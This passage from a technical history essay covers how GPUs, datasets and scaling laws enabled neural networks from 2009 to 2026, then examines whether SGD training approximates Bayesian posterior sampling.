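|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 |

The larger speed-ups come mostly from the ordinary processor taking longer per weight. Between the second row and the last, its time per weight roughly quadruples, while the graphics card's falls by only about an eighth. A program that handled large matrices better on the ordinary processor might have kept the speed-up closer to 15 times. But researchers had to use the programs available, and Raina and colleagues had chosen the fastest of those they tried. They cut the time to train a four-layer network with about 100 million weights from several weeks to around a day. Earlier networks of this type had between 1.6 and 3.8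 million weights.

Those experiments measured speed, so they left open whether larger networks would be more accurate. In 2010 Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Luca Gambardella and Jürgen Schmidhuber answered this for MNIST. They trained ordinary layered networks with plain backpropagation and the same S-shaped function that LeCun had used in the 1990s, without convolution or layer-by-layer pretraining. Their best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights, and trained on newly distorted digits in every pass. It got 0.35% of the test digits wrong. The best plain networks in LeCun's 1998 comparison had error rates of 2.45% after training on distorted digits and 1.6% when a program first straightened slanted digits.

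Cireşan and colleagues trained their network in nearly five days on a GTX 280 graphics card. They found that the card ran backpropagation about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, which would have needed about six months for the same run. This is some of the clearest evidence that a lack of computing power had held networks back, since the training method was old and the only labelled data were the 60,000 digits that LeCun had used.

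Graphics processors sped up SVMs too. Bryan Catanzaro, Narayanan Sundaram and Kurt Keutzer reported in 2008 that SVM training ran 9 to 35 times as fast on a graphics processor as with a standard program on an ordinary processor. But the time for one pass of network training grows in proportion to the number of examples, whereas the table of kernel values grows with the square of that number, reaching a trillion entries for a million examples. Cheaper computing therefore helped networks more as datasets grew.

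### The 2012 ImageNet result

The large dataset came from Fei-Fei Li, who began building ImageNet at Princeton in 2007. It eventually had 14 million labelled photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. Li and her student Jia Deng first calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label the images. They finished in two years by hiring people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks that made labelling cheaper independently of advances in chips.

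Li's team then set up a yearly contest with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. SVMs won in 2010 and 2011. To avoid the huge table of kernel values, both winners used linear SVMs on hand-designed features. The 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result, and according to Understanding AI, Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too difficult for most algorithms.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, now called AlexNet, in an image-recognition contest. It had 60 million weights in eight layers, and they trained it for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each. An entry could make five guesses for each image, and it made an error if all five were wrong. Gao's *A brief history of deep learning* gives error rates of 15.3% for Hinton's team and 26.2% for the runner-up.

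The winning error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on extra ImageNet images. A single network's error rate was about 18%, still far ahead of the other entries. Averaging several networks resembles the posterior predictive, but Krizhevsky and colleagues weighted the networks equally and had no posterior from which to set the weights.

In the same year, Google took a more expensive approach, training a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 ordinary processor cores (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012, *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*). In 2013, Adam Coates and colleagues at Stanford trained networks of that size in a few days on three machines with graphics processors.

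### LeCun's network of 1989, then and in 2022

One small network lets us separate the effect of faster computers from that of better methods. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a convolutional network on 7,291 digits from US mail. It had 9,760 weights, but units shared them, so one example took about 64,000 multiplications. Training made 23 passes through the digits, or 167,693 presentations, and took three days on a Sun-4 workstation.

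These figures give the speed of the computation. At six FLOPs per multiplication, to include the additions and the backward pass, training took

$$167{,}693\times 64{,}000\times 6 \approx 6.4\times10^{10}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

Three days is 259,200 seconds, so the Sun workstation performed about 250,000 FLOPs per second. At two FLOPs per interconnect, that is 125,000 interconnects per second, half of what the DARPA study gave for an older Sun. The count leaves out some work, including the curvature estimates in LeCun's training method, and the simulator probably added overhead.

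LeCun's accounts differ on how long LeNet 5 took to train on older computers, with several months given in the 1995 comparison and several weeks in the 1998 paper. LeNet 5 has about 340,000 connections, so at the same speed this Sun would have needed nearly four months for 20 passes through 60,000 digits. Even ten passes, after which the test error levelled off, would have taken two months, so the 1995 estimate looks closer.

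In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times as fast as the original. The network was tiny and processed one example at a time, so it used little of the laptop's capacity and ran more slowly on a modern graphics card. Karpathy estimated that processing the examples together could make the card about 100 times as fast.

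He then added newer methods one after another, and separately tried a larger training set. The original data seem to be lost, so he used shrunken MNIST digits.

| Training | Error on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| LeCun's original, 1989 | 5.0% |
| Karpathy's rerun with similar methods | 4.1% |
| Log loss instead of squared error | 4.4% |
| The above, plus an optimiser that adapts the step for each weight | 3.6% |
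| The above, plus random shifts of one pixel and 60 passes | 2.2% |
| The above, plus dropout, a simpler unit function and 80 passes | 1.6% |
| Similar methods to 1989, but 50,000 digits and 100 passes | 2.7% |
| All the newer methods and 50,000 digits | 1.25% |

Dropout sets some units' outputs to zero at random during training, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one unit. The simpler unit function, which replaces negative values with zero, made little difference on its own here. The largest single gain came from shifting the images, which provides slightly new examples without collecting more images.

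The newer methods cut the errors by about 60% with the original number of digits. They made training almost four times as long, so the same result would have taken the Sun about 12 days. LeCun's group could have run that training in 1989 if they had known the methods. Using seven times as much data with methods close to the old ones cut the errors by only a third, and 100 passes through 50,000 digits would have taken the Sun three months. Combining the extra data with the newer methods corrected about seven more digits out of 2,007, which could be partly luck.

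On this task, better methods therefore helped more than additional data, and they needed only modest extra computing. But finding good methods takes many trials. A workstation that takes three days per run can complete about 120 trials a year, while a laptop that takes 90 seconds can complete nearly 1,000 a day.

### Were computers millions of times too slow?

Hinton's explanation of why neural networks had fallen behind changed over time. In the abstract of his talk *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, from around 2011, he blamed a shortage of labelled data and the difficulty of optimisation, and did not mention slow computers. In the 2012 lecture he said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. In a later version, which Gao reproduces, he raised these figures to millions and thousands, and added that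 researchers had initialised the weights "in a stupid way" and used the wrong type of nonlinearity (the fixed function each unit applies).

AlexNet takes about 720 million multiplications to process one image in a forward pass, and its training went through 1.2 million images about 90 times. By the same calculation as before, that is about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or 10¹² per second over five and a half days. The two graphics cards were therefore about four million times as fast as LeCun's Sun, and nearly 90,000 times as fast as the server that trained LeNet-5 in two to three days in 1998. So "millions" is right for training AlexNet on a workstation of the late 1980s, although the Sun was fast enough for reading digits.

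A few computers of the 1980s came much closer to the speed needed to train AlexNet. At its benchmark speed, IBM's GF11 would have taken nearly four years, about 260 times as long as the training took in 2012. But the GF11 was a single experimental supercomputer, whereas two graduate students trained AlexNet on graphics cards that cost $1,000.

Whether Hinton's claim about data holds depends on how one counts. ImageNet's contest had about 165 times as many labelled images as LeCun's set of 1989 and 20 times as many as MNIST. Both ratios are closer to Hinton's "hundreds" than to his "thousands". Each photograph also had far more pixel values, so the network received about 100,000 times as many in total as LeCun's did. Cireşan's result shows that for digits, distorted copies of existing images could largely replace newly labelled ones.

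Initialisation seems to have mattered less than Hinton suggested. LeCun's group was already scaling initial weights according to each unit's number of inputs in 1989. Cireşan and colleagues trained five hidden layers from small random weights, and AlexNet also started from random weights. The layer-by-layer pretraining of 2006 helped revive interest in deep networks, but researchers with enough labelled data and fast graphics cards soon dropped it.

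The choice of activation function barely affected Karpathy's small network, but Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a four-layer convolutional network reached the same training error about six times as fast with the simpler function as with an S-shaped one. If the same factor held for AlexNet, training it with the S-shaped function would have taken more than a month instead of six days.

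## 2012 to 2026: How much computation grew, and which cost objections remain

AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to train in 2012. Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, according to the research group Epoch AI. That is about a billion times as many in under 13 years, an average increase of about fivefold per year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the same rate for the largest language models since 2020.

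Grok 4 was still the largest known run in mid-2026, but companies rarely publish these figures, so a larger run may exist. If the trend held, the largest run of late 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. However, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

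### More money, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown 3.5 times a year. That leaves a factor of about 1.4 a year for cheaper computing, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Because the two factors multiply, their shares can be compared on a logarithmic scale, where higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth in computation.

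Some of the money paid for longer training runs. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the fivefold yearly growth in training computation, although Epoch AI puts the share at a third when it counts from 2018. Chips also got faster. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price, which is a performance gain of 1.8 times a year over about nine years. Longer runs and faster chips together account for growth of 2.5 times a year, so developers must also have roughly doubled the number of chips per run each year.

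Cheap computing therefore explains the use of neural networks in 2012 better than in 2026. AlexNet ran on graphics cards that cost $1,000. Once such networks proved useful, companies were willing to pay far more. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Training runs can't keep growing at this rate for long. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, its share of that capacity rises by half every year. Epoch AI also expects frontier runs to last about nine months by around 2027 and argues that longer ones would not make economic sense. With investment in AI already approaching $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI warned that even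 faster growth in chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

### A modern chip beside the fly and the human

One GB300 chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second with 16-bit numbers. At two FLOPs per interconnect, that is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ interconnects per second. This is five billion times the speed of the Sun workstation in the DARPA study of 1988, and more than a million times the study's figure for a fly. Eight chips would match its figure for a human, 10¹⁶ interconnects per second. Real training programs often reach less than half of a chip's peak speed, so 20 chips may be more realistic.

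The human figure is extremely uncertain. The study's neuron count was about right, but many neuroscientists put the connections per neuron closer to 10,000 than to 1,000, and an average neuron probably fires closer to once a second than to 100 times. Depending on the values used, the study's calculation gives anything from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷.

Nobody knows whether one signal crossing one connection is equivalent to one multiplication. Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second would be enough to match the brain's abilities with the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. A single GB300 already exceeds the lower figure, but that speed doesn't produce anything like human abilities without suitable software and training.

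### Scaling laws

Critics in the 1980s doubted that success on small problems would carry over to large ones, and the connectionists had no good answer. Later researchers measured it. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported in 2017 that error on translation, speech, image and text tasks fell as a power of the number of training examples. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found similar curves in 2020 for the size of a language model, its data and its computation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula:

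$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the average log loss per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406$, $B = 411$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

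DeepMind's largest model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Training a network with a quarter of the weights on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about the same computation, but the predicted loss is lower, at 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained this network, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

The formula only partly answers the critics' objections. Small runs do predict large ones, and the computation needed grows as a power of the improvement instead of exponentially. But the power is so high that, even with the best division between weights and data, halving the part of the loss above $E$ takes about 90 times as much computation. The formula also does not contradict Tesauro and Janssens's finding that each extra input made parity about four times as slow to learn, because it describes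 average loss on ordinary text, where a few nearby words usually tell you a lot about the next one.

Kaplan's group recommended spending most extra computation on larger networks, while Hoffmann's recommended increasing weights and data in equal proportion. In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to how Kaplan's group had counted computation and tuned its training. The same year, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann's published numbers did not fit the group's own data. Their new fit raised $E$ to 1.82 and lowered the estimated increase in computation needed to halve the loss above $E$ from 90-fold to about 50-fold.

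The most recent data are in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by only 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The typical probability given to the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

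This pattern is hard to check against a scaling law because OpenAI plotted the losses against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished the chart had used training FLOPs instead. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the sample was small and that a change in how the models divide text into tokens might have distorted the comparison. But if the chart is roughly right, OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while this loss hardly changed.

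Most of that improvement probably came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Jared Kaplan, now at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is useful for forecasting a model's strength after the first stage of training but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the improvement that loss does not capture. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about half as fast at a fixed loss as at the frontier. The scaling laws of 2017 to 2022 therefore describe only part of how current models improve.

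### The falling price of a given capability

The largest training runs became more expensive, but the price of a given level of performance fell sharply. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI), Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

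Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Reaching that score cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold fall. This is an extreme case, since at the average rate the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. Prices usually fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year. Two years later, they fall less than fivefold a year.

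Cheaper hardware explains little of this. A yearly gain of 49% in chip performance per dollar would cut prices by a factor of only about 1.5 a year. Better algorithms contributed more, about threefold a year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). That study divided out the falling price of hardware and looked only at open models, which any company may run, so competition keeps margins low. If both estimates also apply to Roodman and Bye's benchmarks, hardware and algorithms together account for a factor of about 4.5, and other causes, such as competition, account for the remaining factor of nearly three. This split is rough because the studies used different data.

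*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier finding that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient over a decade in which computation grew ten-million-fold. In its own experiments, some innovations saved a larger share of the computation at larger scales, so no single figure applies to every network. Epoch AI thinks that the computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, but warns that different statistical assumptions can change some estimates almost tenfold.

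The philosopher Toby Ord objects that newer reasoning models shift costs from training to use. They produce long written calculations for each question, and a company can't spread the cost of these over all its users as it can with training. Epoch AI replied that this cost may not stay high, since the price of reaching a given capability falls so quickly. That answers the objection for a fixed task, but someone who always wants the best available answer may still pay more each year.

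### Whether rival methods could have used the same chips

Growth in computing also has not settled whether neural networks approximate ideal Bayesian learning. A lower average log loss means better predictions, but nobody knows how far current models are from the lowest possible loss. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above that minimum by Hoffmann's fit and 0.16 above it by the later fit. An average also gives little weight to rare inputs, where a good prior would help most.

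The growth doesn't prove that networks were the best use of the computation, either. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods able to use more computation are eventually the most effective. In chess, Go, speech and vision, researchers gained for a while by building human knowledge into their programs, but search and learning overtook those programs as computers improved.

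Sara Hooker, then at Google, gave a different explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that an idea may win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better. One of her examples was the capsule network, Hinton's design for tracking how the parts of an object fit together. Its operations ran poorly on chips built for ordinary networks. She warned that trying something different gets more expensive as chips become more specialised.

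The history of Boltzmann machines supports Hooker's view. Updating units one at a time leaves most of a chip idle when it can do thousands of calculations at once, and Hinton's group revived the restricted version in 2006, which avoids one-at-a-time updates. Transformers also succeeded partly because they suit the hardware. They can train on all the tokens of a passage at once, while the recurrent networks they replaced had to process the tokens in order.

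Hooker's explanation works less well for the Bayesian methods of the 1990s. A graphics card speeds up both Neal's sampler and ordinary training, so the sampler still takes many times as long.

Gaussian processes consist almost entirely of matrix calculations, which graphics cards do very well. Exact prediction from ImageNet's 1.2 million training images would take about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, only slightly more than AlexNet's training. But the covariance matrix would fill nearly six terabytes, about a thousand times the memory of AlexNet's two cards, and the model would still have learned no features. For a trillion examples, the same method would need about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOPs, more than 600 million times Grok 4's total. Sutton's explanation fits better here, since no plausible chip could make up for computation that grows as the cube of the number of examples. His lesson gives less guidance on which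 of the methods that do scale will win, and Hooker's claim is hard to test because nobody built comparable chips for the methods that lost out.

### Energy, data and sample efficiency

**Energy.** Training Grok 4 would have taken nearly 500 gigawatt-hours if it had been done entirely on Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, running at 40% of their peak speed and using 1,400 watts each, including cooling. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and uses 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, less than a hundred-thousandth as much.

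The usual reply is that a company trains a model once for all its users. Five hundred gigawatt-hours divided among 100 million users is five kilowatt-hours each, though answering their questions takes more electricity. Electricity is also a modest part of the expense. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

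This reply addresses the price of energy better than the quantity used. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) reports, using figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, that the power needed for training doubles about every year. Training runs also become 1.4 times as long each year, so the energy per run nearly triples each year. More efficient chips have slowed this increase but haven't stopped it.

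**Data.** The same report says that language models' training sets double about every eight months, which is faster than people write new text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Developers can stretch the supply of text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text. Models can also write training material, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs little new text from people. OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 than before, so a shortage of text had not stopped its progress. But that loss was measured on code, which may be easier to generate and check than other writing. The result may not hold for subjects where answers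 can't be checked easily.

**Sample efficiency.** A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by age 13. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many words. Halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data takes 12 times as much text by Hoffmann's formula, and about seven times as much by the later fit.

Defenders of neural networks reply that evolution has already shaped a child's brain, which in Bayesian terms gives the child a better prior. This can be only part of the answer. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to store the equivalent of trillions of words, though it could specify an excellent way of learning. Another reply is that the fair comparison begins after training, when a language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. The trillions of training tokens then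 count as data used to acquire a prior.

That reply is convincing only for tasks that resemble something in the training data. For other tasks, Bayesian methods may keep their old advantage on small datasets. A company with most of the web to train on can make up for inefficient learning with more computing, but a laboratory with 200 patients who have a rare disease can't get data from 20,000 by spending more.

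## 2016 to 2026: Whether ordinary training samples from the Bayesian posterior

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on photographs with random labels. The networks memorised the labels perfectly, and training was only moderately slower than with the correct labels. Such a network could also fit the correct labels and still misclassify most new images. Networks trained on correct labels usually do well on new images, so something must favour the weight settings that generalise.

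SGD itself may be biased toward these settings. A Bayesian might answer that they take up far more of the space of possible weights, so almost any method of finding a good fit would end at one of them. If SGD reached each setting that fits the data with probability proportional to its prior probability, it would be sampling from the posterior.

### Langevin dynamics and the noise in SGD

Adding the right random noise to gradient descent turns it into a posterior sampler. As in MacKay's framework, let $M(w)$ be minus the logarithm of prior times likelihood, up to a constant. Each step of Langevin dynamics is

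$$w \leftarrow w - h\,\nabla M(w) + \sqrt{2h}\;\xi$$

where $h$ is the step size and $\xi$ is fresh Gaussian noise with a variance of one for each weight. This is Neal's rolling-ball sampler with a new random push after every step and no final accept-or-reject stage.

The case of a single weight $w$ with $M(w)=\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$ shows why it works. The gradient part of the step multiplies $w$ by $1-ha$, which lowers its variance $v$ by about $2hav$. The noise raises the variance by $2h$. These effects balance at $v=1/a$, which is the variance of the posterior.

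*Stochastic natural gradient descent draws posterior samples in function space* (Smith, Duckworth and colleagues, 2018) states the general result with a temperature $T$. If the noise has variance $2hT$ and the steps are small, the weights eventually follow a distribution proportional to $e^{-M(w)/T}$. At $T=1$ this is the posterior, and lower temperatures concentrate the distribution on the best-fitting weights.

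SGD already has some randomness, because the gradient on a random batch differs from the gradient on all the data, but this noise differs from the noise that Langevin sampling requires. Its variance shrinks with the square of the step size, whereas the variance of Langevin noise shrinks in proportion to the step size. Langevin noise is also equally strong in every direction, while SGD's noise tends to be stronger in directions where the loss curves more steeply.

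In 2011 Max Welling and Yee-Whye Teh used the difference in size by adding Langevin noise to SGD and gradually reducing the step size, so that the added noise came to dominate the batch noise and the samples approached the posterior. But small steps make exploration slow. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, accept that the method can in principle sample a deep network's posterior, but only over unrealistically long runs.

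### How closely SGD can match one peak of the posterior

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, asked how well SGD does without any added noise. If the learning rate stays constant, SGD moves to the bottom of a bowl and then keeps bouncing around it. They worked out the distribution of its positions under four assumptions:

- The noise in the gradient is Gaussian.
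- Its covariance, $C$ for a single example, is the same throughout the region that SGD visits.
- The steps are small enough to treat the motion as continuous.
- The loss in that region is a quadratic bowl that curves upwards in every direction.

The positions then settle into a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum. Its covariance $\Sigma$ satisfies

$$A\Sigma + \Sigma A = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C$$

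where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ is the batch size and $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. For one weight with curvature $a$ and noise variance $c$, the variance is $\eta c/(2aB)$. The posterior for $N$ examples has variance $1/(Na)$, so the two agree when

$$\eta = \frac{2B}{Nc}$$

With many weights, the learning rate that brings SGD closest to the posterior has the same form, with $c$ replaced by the average noise variance across the weights.

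A single learning rate can match the overall width of the posterior but usually not its shape. Suppose a model has two independent weights, and the noise variance is 100 times as large for one as for the other. At the best learning rate, SGD's variance is about twice the posterior's for the noisier weight and about a fiftieth of it for the other. If the noise in each direction is proportional to the curvature, as it roughly is near a good fit, the formula gives SGD the same spread in every direction, whereas the posterior is narrow in steep directions and wide in flat ones.

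Under the same assumptions, replacing the learning rate with a suitable matrix makes SGD sample the posterior exactly. But for $k$ weights that matrix has $k^2$ entries, which creates the same difficulty as in MacKay's calculation of the evidence. Smith and colleagues proved a related result for natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to how strongly the weights affect the predictions. Near a minimum, natural gradient descent samples the posterior at a temperature of about $\eta N/(2B)$, if the learning rate is very small and the network's predictions are close to the true probabilities. With 50,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.01, a batch size of 250 would give a temperature of one. In their experiments, averaging the sampled networks gave the lowest test loss near the batch size for which the formula gives a temperature of one.

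Mandt and colleagues also concluded that, under their assumptions, no sampler that uses batches can produce more than one independent sample per pass through the data. One pass per sample would still take far less computation than the 1,000 passes per trajectory in the example of Neal's sampler.

They illustrated the match with linear and logistic regression, where the loss has a single minimum. Deep networks violate the assumptions in several ways. They often have more weights than examples, so the weights can move in many directions without changing any output on the training data. The loss is flat and the batch noise is zero in these directions, which are a central topic of singular learning theory. A network that classifies every training example correctly can also keep lowering its log loss by making its outputs more extreme, so without weight decay there may be no minimum for the weights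 to fluctuate around. Practitioners also usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which shrinks the spread of the weights towards a point.

Even where the assumptions hold, the analysis covers only one bowl. The time SGD needs to escape a bowl typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. The theory therefore does not establish how often SGD ends up at each of many solutions, which matters more for generalisation.

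### Batch size and broad minima

Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, took up the choice between solutions. LeCun had suggested in 1998 that SGD's fluctuations might favour broad minima, and Smith and Le derived a measure of how strong the fluctuations are:

$$g = \eta\left(\frac{N}{B}-1\right) \approx \frac{\eta N}{B}$$

Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves this noise scale almost unchanged. If the noise scale determines how well a network generalises, the best batch size should rise in proportion to the learning rate and to the number of examples.

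They tested this on MNIST with a network of 800 hidden units. With 1,000 training images and a fixed learning rate, batches of 30 gave better test accuracy than using all 1,000 images at once. The network failed to train with batches smaller than about ten, so accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size was proportional to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. It was also proportional to the number of training examples once there were more than about 20,000.

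Smith and Le explained the peak using the evidence, which is high for minima that are both deep and broad. The gradient moves the weights towards deep minima, and the noise drives them out of narrow ones. They could calculate the evidence only for a linear classifier with 785 weights, trained on 800 images of zeros and ones. The classifier could memorise the training set when the labels were random, but the evidence was always higher for guessing. With correct labels, the strength of weight decay that gave the highest evidence also gave the lowest test loss.

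Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that the breadth of a minimum is arbitrary. In a network whose units replace negative values with zero, multiplying the weights into a unit by ten and dividing the weights out of it by ten changes the curvature but not the function the network computes. Smith and Le replied that the evidence depends on the curvature relative to the prior, and the rescaling changes both, so the effects cancel.

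The scaling rules held up well, but they are weak evidence that SGD samples from the posterior. Bayes' rule sets the temperature at one, whereas Smith and Le chose the noise scale by test accuracy. A preference for broad minima also doesn't imply sampling, because a procedure that always chose the broadest minimum would show the same preference. A posterior sampler should reach narrower minima too, in proportion to their share of the posterior probability.

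### Counting functions instead of weights

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the proportions directly. They recorded which function the network computes, rather than where its weights end up. The posterior probability of a function, $P_B(f \mid S)$, is its share of the random weight settings that fit the training set $S$. For training, $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$ is the chance that SGD, starting from random weights, ends at $f$.

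Nobody can list a network's outputs for every possible image, so they identified each function by its labels for a small test set. With 100 test images and two classes, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions.

To estimate $P_{SGD}$, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, usually stopping each run after the first pass with no training errors, and counted how often each list of test labels appeared. They estimated $P_B$ using the Gaussian process that an infinitely wide network becomes in Neal's limit, which other researchers had extended to several layers. Sampling random weights was impractical because they would practically never fit 10,000 images. For networks trained with squared error, they drew functions directly from the Gaussian process. For the log loss, they needed a further approximation, which made the estimates less accurate.

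The main experiment used two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 MNIST digits to tell odd from even. A million training runs and a million draws from the Gaussian process gave these results:

- Both methods found 913 of the same functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws.
- A few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under either method.
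- For these common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten.
- The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

SGD and the posterior both gave most of their probability to the same tiny group of functions, while the average function that fits the training data has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. On that scale, a match to within a factor of ten is close, though it would be poor for a coin's chance of heads.

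The correlation was also strong for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. It was reasonable for a recurrent network that classified film reviews, and fairly good on a small set of radar measurements. Adding a layer that keeps only the strongest response in each patch of an image made training find one especially accurate function more often, and it also raised that function's posterior probability. The posterior can therefore help explain why one network design works better than another.

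They also found that each test image had its own chance of being misclassified, roughly independent of the others, which makes the agreement less surprising. To match the probabilities of all the common functions, two methods mostly need to agree on which of the 100 images are hard, and any two good classifiers might do that to some extent.

### Where training settings and noisy labels break the match

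The trained networks depended on the batch size, although the posterior does not. With log loss and Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, the average test error on MNIST was 1.13% with batches of 32, 2.20% with batches of 128 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14%, which is broadly consistent with Smith and Le's noise scale. With squared error, larger batches gave better results.

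Mingard and colleagues call such differences second-order. That is fair when the question is why networks generalise at all, since an untuned network that gets 97% of digits right already does far better than chance. But halving the error rate matters a lot to someone choosing a training method.

The choice of optimiser made a smaller difference. Adam and Adagrad reached each function with very similar frequency, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. All four adapt the step size for each weight. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that such methods may partly undo the advantage that simple functions get from occupying a lot of weight space, because an optimiser that moves at a more even pace through the space of functions gives that volume less influence. They offer this as a possible explanation of why adaptive methods often generalise worse than plain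 SGD, but do not test it.

Ordinary training did not approximate the posterior when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior draws, but only 24.3% of the training runs. The posterior also predicted much better, with an average test error of 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for the trained networks.

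They explain both the match and the failure by how much weight space each function occupies. A function's posterior probability depends on this volume, while which function SGD finds depends on how many starting points lead to it. If one function occupies a trillion times as much weight space as another, far more starting points will probably lead to it too. With noisy labels, the functions that fit the data differ much less in volume, so the details of training have more influence on which one SGD finds.

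### Why the prior favours simple functions

These large differences in volume come from the way weights map to functions. Many weight settings produce the same simple function, such as one that gives nearly every input the same label, while a complicated function requires a more exact combination of weights. For randomly chosen weights, the probability of a function tends to fall exponentially with its complexity:

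$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

Here $K(f)$ is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network. The tendency to favor functions with short descriptions is called simplicity bias.

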